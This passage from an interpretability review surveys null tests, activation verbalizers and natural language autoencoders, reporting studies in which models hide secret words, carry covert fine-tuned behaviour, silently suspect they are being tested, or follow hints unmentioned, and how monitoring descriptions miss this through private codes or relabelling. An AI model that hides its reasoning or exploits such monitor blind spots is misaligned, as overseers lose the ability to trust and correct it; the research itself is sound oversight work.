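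However, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves up to 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Two random directions in the main model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so the autoencoder could still learn a lot. Completely fixed decoders did clearly worse in some respects. They explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary autoencoder, and scored about 0.6 on changing facts.

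Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When the features appeared with realistically varied frequencies, four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. This is stronger evidence that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well while learning the wrong features, because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, and do not reject the method.

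### Explanations as statistical estimates

Méloux and colleagues ran a version of the dead salmon experiment on BERT. They gave 300 film reviews to a copy of the model with random weights and averaged its activations over each review. They then tested many components of the activations for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Several passed the usual 5% threshold because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for multiple tests. A probe trained on the activations also predicted sentiment better than chance.

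The correction would probably remove the correlations, but not the probe's success. Random layers pass on information about which words a review contains, and words like "awful" help predict sentiment. The probe's accuracy is real, but it doesn't show that BERT had learned to analyse sentiment.

The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error comes from limited data and unstable methods, as when a different sample of text leads to a different label. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly, as when a single concept is used to describe a unit that responds to both cats and cars. An explanation is non-identifiable if incompatible alternatives fit equally well. Finally, the claim may not match the measurement, as when researchers test whether a probe can recover sentiment and report that the network computes it.

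Méloux and colleagues consider non-identifiability the deepest of these problems. One source is underspecification, where the evidence leaves too many possible explanations. This mainly affects probes, heat maps and sparse autoencoders. Interventions are affected more by networks having several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour. More data of the same kind reduces estimation error but doesn't help choose between explanations that make the same predictions about that data.

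Their proposal is to treat an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

L(e) = E[D(q(C), Sₑ(q))]

where q is a question drawn from a chosen set, q(C) is the network's actual answer, Sₑ(q) is the answer given by explanation e, and D measures the difference. For the label "dog detector", each question could be whether the unit fires on a particular photograph. If the photographs include dogs and cats but no wolves, "dogs" and "dogs or wolves" have the same error. Adding photographs of wolves separates them. Under this approach, a researcher would state the set of questions, the kinds of explanation considered and the measure of error, and would report all the explanations that remain possible instead of picking one.

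The null test then becomes a significance test. The researcher applies the method to the real network and to B randomised ones, and scores each explanation in the same way. If k of the randomised networks score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the real one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty random networks are enough to bring p below 0.05, but only if none of them matches or beats the real one.

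Méloux and colleagues tried this on the sentiment probes with 100 random copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. Later layers did show an upward trend. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better. Where the difference was not significant, the trained layers may still contain information about sentiment or grammar, but this test, with this amount of data, did not detect an improvement over what random layers already pass on.

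The choice of null model determines what the comparison measures. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, from which a probe already explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the model, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The comparison therefore measures what the trained layers add to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings as well would have measured the effect of training as a whole.

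### Beating the null model

A wrong explanation can still pass a null test. In the earlier chest X-ray example, the label "lung opacity" would fit the unit that detects a hospital's markings much better than it would fit any unit in a random network. The better fit shows that training made a difference, but not that the unit learned to detect what the label describes.

Even if a feature scores higher than it would in a random network, the trained network might not use it. A dog detector whose outgoing connections are all zero can't affect the output, but it would beat a random network by as much as a connected detector on any score based on activations.

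Failing the test can also be misleading because a random network, unlike the dead salmon, does process its input, and its architecture affects how. Adebayo and colleagues note that networks with random weights can be useful for tasks such as removing noise from an image. Convolutional layers with random filters also respond differently to edges than to uniform areas, so a method that finds edges in such a network may be describing it correctly.

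Whether this matters depends on the claim. "This feature activates on the word trainers" can be true of both a random model and a trained one, so a null test gives no reason to withdraw it. "The model learned a concept of coaching" needs evidence that wouldn't also appear in a random model. A trained model may also use information that is already present in its random counterpart. If probes find a word's part of speech with 80% accuracy in a random network and 82% in a trained one, training adds only two points, but later layers of the trained network could still depend on all of the part-of-speech information.

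## Do verbal descriptions of activations say more than the input text does?

Even a random network passes on information about the words in its input. A verbalizer can therefore describe an activation accurately while revealing only what a person could learn by reading the prompt. To find out whether it reveals more, researchers have to work out where its answers come from.

### Putting an activation into a second model

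Language models normally receive text, so a verbalizer needs another way to take in an activation. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) overwrites one of the verbalizer's own activations. It runs the target model, the one being explained, on a prompt and copies its activation at one token and layer. It then runs the verbalizer on a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replaces the activation at X with the copy. The verbalizer then writes a continuation. For the last token of "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed from layer to layer, from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander.

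The method needs no training if the second model is a copy of the target. The second prompt contains none of the original text, so the second model gets information about that text only from the copied activation. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the second model's remaining layers can add information. If the activation contains only Alexander's name, those layers might supply his birthplace. *SelfIE* (2024) uses a similar approach to have a model explain its own activations.

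Both methods give the second model an input it was never trained to read. *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) instead trains a copy of the target model to answer questions about activations. It puts an instruction, such as one to adopt a certain personality, before a message and records the target's activations. A GPT model writes questions and answers about the instruction, and the copy learns to produce the answers from the activations. For example, the answer to a question about the assistant's tone is "Formal and professional".

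Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, use the same idea with more varied training data. Their verbalizers, called activation oracles, learn from about a million examples. These include 64,000 from LatentQA and 336,000 yes-or-no questions about texts, such as whether a review is positive. In the other 600,000, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the tokens that the activations came from. The researchers add each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token:

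h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4), the result is (3, 9) whether v is (0, 200) or (0, 2), so the oracle receives the direction of the activation but not its overall size.

Someone with the full text could, in principle, answer nearly all of the oracles' training questions, so the training rewards an oracle for recovering the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) adds that activations may often lack the answers to LatentQA's questions, which could teach an oracle to guess or be vague. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and found that the oracles often gave an answer even when their confidence was low.

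### Privileged information

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines privileged information as information that a researcher can get from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model or using other external methods. A verbalizer should at least provide information that a researcher can learn from the activation but not from reading the prompt.

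For example, the prompt "My name is Alice" doesn't include where Alice is from. If the target model learned in training that this Alice is Canadian, its activation might encode that fact, and a verbalizer could report it. The description would then contain information that isn't in the prompt, although a researcher might also get it by asking the target model directly.

A correct answer might instead come from text that the verbalizer recovered from the activation, or from its own knowledge. Three controls help to separate these explanations:

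| Control | What the researcher does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only baseline | Gives a model the prompt and the question, but no activation | If it scores as well as the verbalizer, the test does not require privileged information |
| Rebuilt-prompt baseline | Reconstructs the prompt from the activation, then answers from the reconstruction | If it scores as well, recovered text is enough to explain the verbalizer's success |
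| Mismatched knowledge | Teaches the target facts that the verbalizer does not know or has learned differently | If the answers match the verbalizer's facts and not the target's, they come from the verbalizer |

### Answering without the activation

Li and colleagues began with six kinds of factual question from earlier studies of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. In one example, the target model's input is a phrase about the New Zealand fifty-cent coin, and the verbalizer must name the country's official currency. As a prompt-only baseline, they gave the phrase and the question to an ordinary copy of the same model.

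With Llama 3, the prompt-only baseline and the LatentQA interpreter both scored 0.64 on average, and Patchscopes scored 0.38. With Ministral, the average scores were 0.68 for the baseline, 0.61 for the interpreter and 0.27 for Patchscopes. The interpreter did better than the baseline on some questions, such as athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76 with Llama 3), but worse on others, such as the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58).

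Patchscopes scored lowest even though it had many more attempts. The researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the second model in turn and counted Patchscopes as correct if any of the outputs contained the right answer. Its score was also unstable. The average rose to 0.49 when they ran the Llama 3 experiments in a different order, but stayed below the baseline.

The verbalizers may still have used the activations to produce these results. The activations were the interpreter's only source for the fact that the phrase was about New Zealand. But either model could have supplied the fact that New Zealand uses the dollar, so the test can't show whether that fact came from the target.

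Li and colleagues then trained a model on 8.8 million passages of text to reconstruct prompts from activations. Given the activations of every token at one layer, the model reconstructed the prompts almost perfectly, consistent with the earlier result that prompts can be recovered exactly. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 that answered from the reconstructed prompts again averaged 0.64, the same as the interpreter.

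Reconstructions from a single token's activation kept the structure of the sentence but changed the details. For example, a 2005 move to Pizza Hut Park became a move to the Emirates Stadium. Answers based on these reconstructions averaged about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. When Patchscopes could use only one combination of layers, its average fell to about 0.1. Recovered text could therefore explain much of Patchscopes' success, but perhaps not all of it. On the constellation questions, full Patchscopes scored 0.28 and the reconstructions 0.05, though a better reconstruction method might close this gap.

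### When the two models know different things

To find out which model's knowledge the answers reflect, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each, and taught the target model the facts about them. In the first version, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second version shuffles the facts, so he is a skier from France. In the third, everything is invented, including the countries and sports, so Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

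The target then read only "My name is" and a name, and the verbalizer had to complete statements about that person. These are the Llama 3 results for country of origin:

| Facts taught to the target | LatentQA interpreter | Patchscopes | Prompt-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 72% | 17% | 36% |
| Shuffled | 3% | 9% | 2% |
| Invented | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 72% may not reflect privileged information, even though the prompt doesn't mention a country. When the interpreter was asked about the shuffled target, 94% of its answers matched the original, plausible facts. It had apparently recovered the name and guessed a country that fit it, although the target had learned a different one. Favourite music showed the same pattern, with 49% of the answers matching the original facts and 6% matching the facts the target had learned.

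Patchscopes did better on shuffled sports and board games, scoring 24% and 27%. But a model without activations scored 19% on both when it had the same number of attempts. With so many guesses and a limited number of popular sports and games, some answers will be right by chance.

The failures on invented facts are harder to interpret. The target had learned these facts, since it completed statements about the people's countries with 86% accuracy and about their other attributes with 50% to 92%. But a model can store a fact in its weights without retrieving it every time it reads a name, and predicting what follows "My name is Gravos Brixuna" rarely requires a favourite sport. In a larger set of invented people, probes trained on the activations were right only 18% to 38% of the time, with at most ten possible answers to each question. The verbalizers may have scored zero partly because the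 activations contained little of this information.

This objection doesn't explain the 94%, because the interpreter's answers were wrong about the target regardless of what the activation lacked. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues taught the verbalizer the invented facts and used a target that had never encountered them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, but the LatentQA interpreter scored 12% to 45% and Patchscopes 24% to 50%, depending on the attribute.

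An answer can even come from the wording of the question. When the question about the New Zealand coin included the claim that the currency must be the shekel, the interpreter's output agreed with it. The output contradicted a more tentative suggestion that it was the forint.

### Facts that are absent from the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues provide the best evidence that verbalizers can say more than the input text does. They made a dataset of shuffled facts about 100 people, taught it to several models, and then gave each model only a name. Their verbalizers, called oracles, had trained on activations from the models before they learned the shuffled facts. The oracles were about 14% accurate on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained verbalizer. On Claude Haiku 3.5, they were 35% accurate.

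Because the facts were shuffled, guessing from a person's name wouldn't help, so the oracles probably did extract some information from the activations. They might still have gotten some answers right by guessing popular ones. Running the same oracle on the target's activations from before it learned the facts would measure this effect. The low scores may also be partly due to the target models, which answered open questions about the people with over 80% accuracy but got only about 55% on yes-or-no questions. The facts may therefore not have been robustly present in the activations.

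In another test, 20 versions of Gemma 2 had each learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle received activations from a prompt that demanded the word but did not contain it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Someone who read only the prompt would have almost no chance of guessing the word.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested a model alongside a version of it trained to give bad advice on one subject, such as finance. They gave both versions the same harmless request for a joke and subtracted the original model's activations from the trained version's, which should remove much of the information about the text. An AI agent that read the oracle's descriptions of the difference could usually identify the subject of the bad advice, about as well as an agent that used a more specialised method.

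These models may be unusually easy to read, because training a model on a narrow task can shift its activations in a consistent direction. A post from March 2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that oracles detected a slight push towards pirate speech before any sign of it appeared in the text, but did much worse on ordinary reasoning. In one experiment, a model received either a complete puzzle or a version with a missing fact, and activations were compared at 54 places where the two versions had identical tokens. When asked whether information was missing, the oracle gave the same answer in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

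The post also describes questions about politically sensitive facts that Chinese models tend to deny. The oracles gave comparable or better answers without any activations, which suggests that they had already learned the facts.

Bauer and colleagues found that some negative results came from how researchers tested the oracles. One oracle usually answered "No" to yes-or-no questions, so it detected flattery with only 50% accuracy. But it gave "Yes" a higher probability when flattery was present, and ranking the cases by that probability produced a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. The post's own test of flattery already used this kind of score and found only 0.55 to 0.60, so a bias toward "No" may not explain that result.

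The number of activations also matters. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. With 50, it scored higher on this task than the prompt-only control, a model that read the full text.

They also used a language model to write new training questions that are less likely to reward text recovery. The language model splits the target's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The answer should be hard to work out from the text of the first part, but plausible to find in that part's activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions raised the average chance-adjusted score on a set of tests from 0.244 to 0.310. With other changes as well, the score reached 0.435.

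Bauer and colleagues recommend asking the oracle several times and keeping only answers that most samples agree on. On the secret-word test, requiring 80% agreement raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but left an answer for only 19% of cases. Agreement helps remove random guesses, but it wouldn't remove a consistent error such as always guessing Pakistan for Mohammad Aziz.

### Blind spots

An oracle can also fail to report information that the activation carries. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. They then trained oracles on activations from these models, expecting an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf".

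The opposite happened. For models that were trained only on the secret-word task and would give hints, oracles trained on the original Qwen identified the secret word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret word, and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word. The activations must have carried the word, since the oracles trained on the original Qwen could identify it. The differences were smaller for models that had learned to refuse requests for the word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

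The blind spot was specific to the word. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Probes could still recover the missing word from activations inside the oracle. Undoing the oracle's training in a group of middle layers also made it more likely to name the word, so the training seems to have affected how the oracle turned the information into an answer.

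One plausible explanation is that the secret word influenced the activations throughout training but was almost never the right answer, so the oracle learned to ignore it. Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact computation responsible, and they tested only one base model and five words.

A poor choice of settings can have a similar effect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that answered 6% of questions correctly when given activations from halfway through the model, but 41% when given activations from three quarters of the way through.

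An oracle's failure to mention a concept can be weak evidence that the concept is absent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a secret word, and the oracle never names the word when it is absent. If the oracle names the word 94% of the time when it is present, a failure to name it lowers the probability that the word is present to about 6%. If the oracle names it only 35% of the time, the probability falls only to about 39%.

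Training the oracle on an earlier version of the model, from before it learned the secret, avoids this blind spot. But *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe…* notes that some unwanted behaviours emerge during a model's initial training, so a version without the behaviour may not be available. In its experiments, oracles trained from a model that already had an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour.

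## Does rebuilding an activation from a description show that the description is true?

Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers researchers already know, so it's hard to train them on information that only the target model contains. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) doesn't need known answers, because one model describes an activation in words and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who developed the method at Anthropic, don't treat this as proof that the description is true.

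### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, each adapted from a copy of the target model. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with the activation h in place of one of the tokens, and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, and a final learned step turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the NLA learns about an activation's direction but not its size.

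Training begins with a warm start because a plain copy of the target model has never received an activation in place of a word, and as a verbalizer it writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text that stop at random points and summarises the features a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. At this stage, the verbalizer imitates guesses that Claude made without seeing the activation.

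The next stage, reinforcement learning, doesn't use the summaries. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and a description gets a higher reward when its reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² is smaller. Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce the higher-reward descriptions, while a penalty keeps its writing close to what it learned in the warm start. At the same time, the reconstructor learns to predict h from the new descriptions.

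Researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. Like R², the score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. The score was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and reached 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs.

The score depends on how varied the inputs are. Suppose the average error is 0.2 and the activations for a broad collection of web text have a variance of 0.8. The score is then 0.75. In a narrower collection with a variance of 0.1, the same error gives a score of −1, which is worse than the score for always predicting the average activation. A high score on web text therefore doesn't guarantee that the descriptions capture differences between similar inputs.

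Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the score rose.

### True and false claims about the input

The verbalizer and reconstructor might develop a hidden code, for example in the order of the paragraphs. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in each description, paraphrased them or translated them into French before giving them to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the score only slightly. Summarising a description in two or three sentences lowered it much more, but summarising also removes information. The results make a code based on exact wording unlikely. They don't show that the descriptions are true, because rewording or translating a false statement doesn't make it true.

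The researchers also had a language model extract claims about the input text from each description and check them. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names, quotations and other details. For example, the description for a text about Korean historical records mentioned a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so the researchers give repeated themes more weight than isolated details.

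In another test, the researchers deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, it worsened more when they deleted true claims than false ones, and more when they deleted false claims related to the text than unrelated ones. This suggests that the training reward favours truth to some extent. But the results were noisy for individual texts, and the advantage of true claims was not enough to make false ones rarer as training went on.

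In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three open models and found a worse trend. As the reconstructions improved, the descriptions became less well written and made more claims that the text contradicted or did not support. An index combining the two problems correlated with the reconstruction score at 0.78 to 0.96. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. For example, when a text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three other names.

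The same descriptions were still informative. A language model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs picked the true continuation of the text from ten options 97% to 99% of the time. It answered questions about properties such as topic, tense and sentiment with 79% to 86% accuracy.

A claim that the text does not support may still be true of the activation. For example, the verbalizer mentioned a rabbit before Claude had written the second line of the couplet, when the word was not yet in the text. A judge comparing the description with the text alone would have marked it as unsupported. The 76% to 93% range therefore doesn't directly estimate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model. Three incompatible versions of someone's name are harder to defend, although the activation may contain only the information that a real name is being given, with the verbalizer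 filling in the rest.

### A relabelling that leaves the score unchanged

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will interpret the descriptions correctly. Suppose an NLA correctly describes some conversations as being about trademarks and others as being about copyright. If we swap the two words in every description and have the reconstructor swap them back before it reads the text, it reads the same text as before, so the rebuilt activations and the score don't change. But a person who reads the new descriptions will be wrong about the topic of all of these conversations.

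The argument works for any relabelling σ that someone can undo without losing information. If V is the verbalizer and R is the reconstructor, the relabelled pair gives

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

for every activation h. The score depends only on the rebuilt activation, so it can't distinguish the two NLAs. Whether a reader understands the descriptions depends on whether the reader and the verbalizer use words in the same way, which the score doesn't measure.

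The proof shows what could happen, but training may rarely produce anything so extreme. The warm start uses ordinary English, and the penalty on changes makes a wholesale swap unlikely. Denamganaï also leaves open the possibility that trained NLAs with better scores tend to be easier to interpret correctly. However, paraphrasing the descriptions would not reliably reveal a swap, because a paraphrase of a false claim about trademarks is still about trademarks.

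Denamganaï cites an experiment by Zhang and Turner in which a high reconstruction score did not mean that the descriptions were true. They trained two NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B. One began with normal summaries, and the other with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false but related to the text. After this warm start, the NLAs scored 0.61 and 0.33. By the end of training, they scored 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first NLA's claims to be plausible and only 0.7% of the second's.

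The share was 21% after the warm start, so reinforcement learning had made the normal NLA less plausible. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, even though its reconstruction score was only 0.61. 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were judged plausible. A higher reconstruction score is therefore a poor reason to trust one NLA over another.

A few true words may explain why the false descriptions worked so well. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when it made up everything else, and an NLA trained only on the part of each summary about the last token reached 0.67. False claims could also help the reconstructor if they vary with the input in a regular way, so training wouldn't necessarily remove them. Training does remove useless text. In a separate run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage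 must be destroyed, and reinforcement learning removed it in fewer than 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping the reconstructor.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to recover an activation, not whether it correctly explains what the activation does. Similarly, a library's shelf mark is enough to find a book but doesn't describe its plot. Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, found that descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. According to Denamganaï, Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the cycle of describing and rebuilding worked, not that the descriptions were good.

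The distinction especially matters for claims that no one can check against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 descriptions indicated such a suspicion. The share of responses counted was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, including seven where Claude never expressed the suspicion in words. It was 4% in transcripts of ordinary coding work. Rewriting the test prompts to be more realistic tended to lower the rate.

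These comparisons are good evidence that the NLA detects something that differs between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation encoding how artificial a prompt looks, or the format of a benchmark, would produce the same pattern, so the results don't show that the activation represents a belief about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also caution against treating the rate as a measure of how strongly Claude believes it is being tested, and recommend using it only to compare conditions.

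### Claims that are false but needed for reconstruction

If a verbalizer's description includes the claim that a trial took place in Boston, a researcher can change "Boston" to "Chicago" and run the reconstructor again. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls a claim grounded if changing it makes the reconstruction worse by more than a chosen threshold. In this narrow sense, "grounded" means only that the reconstructor depends on the claim.

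Dingeto tested 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims were grounded (1.6% to 4.2%, depending on the threshold). This is a lower bound, because the test can miss claims that matter. In a related check, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Still, paraphrasing the descriptions left the score largely intact, while hiding the content words made it collapse, which suggests that the reconstructor relies mainly on the general subject. If "Boston" and "Chicago" lead to the same reconstruction, training doesn't reward naming the correct city.

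Much of the missing detail may not have been in the activation, since probes recovered specific facts only about a third as accurately as the general subject. To separate this problem from faults in the descriptions, Dingeto trained small models on stories and marketplace scenes generated from templates, so the content of every text was known exactly.

In all five standard runs, the NLA used some false wording that the reconstructor depended on. For example, if the verbalizer writes "lamp" whenever the object is a key, and the reconstructor learns to treat "lamp" as meaning a key, correcting the word would make the reconstruction worse. Ordinary training produced this false wording, which is a small version of Denamganaï's relabelling. Deleting or changing a claim can show that the reconstructor depends on it, but not that it's true.

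Dingeto exposed these private codes by using a second reconstructor that had never seen the first pair's descriptions. Where the codes appeared in the text, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop can't be explained by the second reconstructor simply being worse.

Denamganaï applied a similar test to two of Anthropic's released NLAs by swapping their reconstructors. Qwen's reconstructor was no better than Gemma's at using Qwen's descriptions to tell true accounts from false ones. Gemma's reconstructor did better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, but only when the true accounts kept their original wording. Private codes may therefore make some NLAs harder for outsiders to read, but they don't appear to be the main problem in either of these two.

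### What a reader can learn from the descriptions

Denamganaï also tested directly whether the descriptions help a reader separate true statements from false ones. The test used chatbot conversations from the WildChat dataset, with activations from Qwen2.5-7B for 96 of them and from Gemma-3-12B for 93. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then made up to eight false versions of each account by changing one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another language model read the NLA's description and chose the account that best matched it.

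Some false versions may be easy to spot without any evidence, for instance because their wording is slightly odd. Denamganaï therefore repeated the test with a description from a different conversation and reported the gain:

gain = (score − score with the wrong description) / (1 − score with the wrong description)

For Qwen, the scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12% (0.052/0.437). For Gemma, the gain was 26%. A language model that read the conversation itself gained almost 100%. The reader did much better when the alternatives were accounts of other conversations, scoring 0.86 with Qwen's descriptions (chance was about 0.5). The descriptions were good enough to identify a conversation but not its details.

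The activation came from a single token near the end of each conversation, so it may have lacked some details. A linear probe of Qwen's activations gained only 17% on the same task, and almost nothing when the true accounts were reworded. This part of the experiment therefore tests what a reader can learn from the whole procedure and doesn't isolate the verbalizer's mistakes.

A second experiment shows more clearly that a description can leave out information that the activation contains. The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. The hint changed the model's answer in some cases and pointed to the answer it would have given anyway in others. The transcripts looked alike, and only a separate run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer.

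On two sets of questions, a linear probe trained to distinguish the two cases scored 0.73 and 0.72 for Qwen and 0.87 and 0.76 for Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned the hint. They described the question, its topic and that an answer was about to follow. Using the descriptions improved readers' judgments of whether the hint had caused the answer by at most 8%. Descriptions from an activation oracle and a simple list of likely words did no better.

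The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples of this exact task, and Denamganaï examined descriptions at only one position in the prompt. Leaving out a hint also isn't the same as making a false claim, but such an omission is hard to detect from the reconstruction score. If the hint's effect accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, a description that leaves it out can still score up to 0.99.

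### Intermediate steps in arithmetic

A verbalizer would be especially useful if it could reveal reasoning that a model does without writing it down. Hu and Greenblatt tested this with about 900 competition mathematics problems. They asked Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B to give the answer immediately, so any working had to happen inside the network. They then examined NLA descriptions of the last activation before the answer.

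On the 123 easiest problems, Gemma and Llama each answered 45 correctly. For Gemma's correct answers, 76% of the descriptions at least hinted at steps that might have led to the answer, but only 16% resembled a chain of reasoning. For its wrong answers, 14% contained hints, and only one description out of 78 resembled a chain of reasoning. Llama's results were similar, while Qwen's descriptions were much less informative. One of the best descriptions, for a problem about the slope of a line, included the right formula, an intermediate value and the final answer, along with some irrelevant material.

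Even the good descriptions might not show how the model reached its answer. A verbalizer that recovered the problem and the likely answer could make up plausible steps between them. This would be easier when the answer is correct, which fits the pattern in the results. Hu and Greenblatt also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 invent descriptions from the problem statements alone. A single invented description usually gave a worse reconstruction than the real one, but the best of ten could match it.

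They then varied one number in a problem, the price of a can of soup. For all three models, predicting the average activation for that problem every time gave a smaller error than the NLA did. The reconstruction score therefore falls below zero, as in the earlier example with small variance. Gemma's NLA still detected some effect of the price, but Qwen's apparently detected none. The models may also have done little step-by-step work internally, so the NLAs may not account for all of the failure.

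### Attempts at repair

One possible fix is to change the reward. Lek and colleagues show that the usual reward does not always increase when a description adds useful information, even if the reconstructor is perfect. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that narrows this to left or right is informative, but the verbalizer gets no extra reward for it, because any single guess of length 1 has an average squared error of 2 with or without the description.

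Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy points between up and right, and the description gives the true direction as horizontal, the reconstructor can infer that the original pointed right. Compared with the ordinary reward, this reward reduced the share of contradicted or unsupported claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for a third model, Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. But most claims were still contradicted or unsupported, and the new reward doesn't require descriptions to be true either.

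Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reward truth directly. They trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B for 500 steps, then for another 50 steps used a language model as a judge to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. The claims became substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other abilities. But when the researchers used this supervision throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can also only check claims about the text, and improving those doesn't guarantee better claims about the model's reasoning.

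Their improved NLA also receives activations from 28 layers and a summary of activations at earlier tokens, because a single activation may not contain the relevant information. These changes helped on most of their tests. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), extends the method to describe the difference between a model's activations before and after further training. This version recovered the secret word for most of the models tested.

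Bazzani and Mossing provide some of the best evidence that NLA descriptions can be useful even if many of their claims are wrong. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blog author's age group, the historical period of a book, or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 wordings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when given NLA descriptions of its activations than when given the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable model could get the information from the text.

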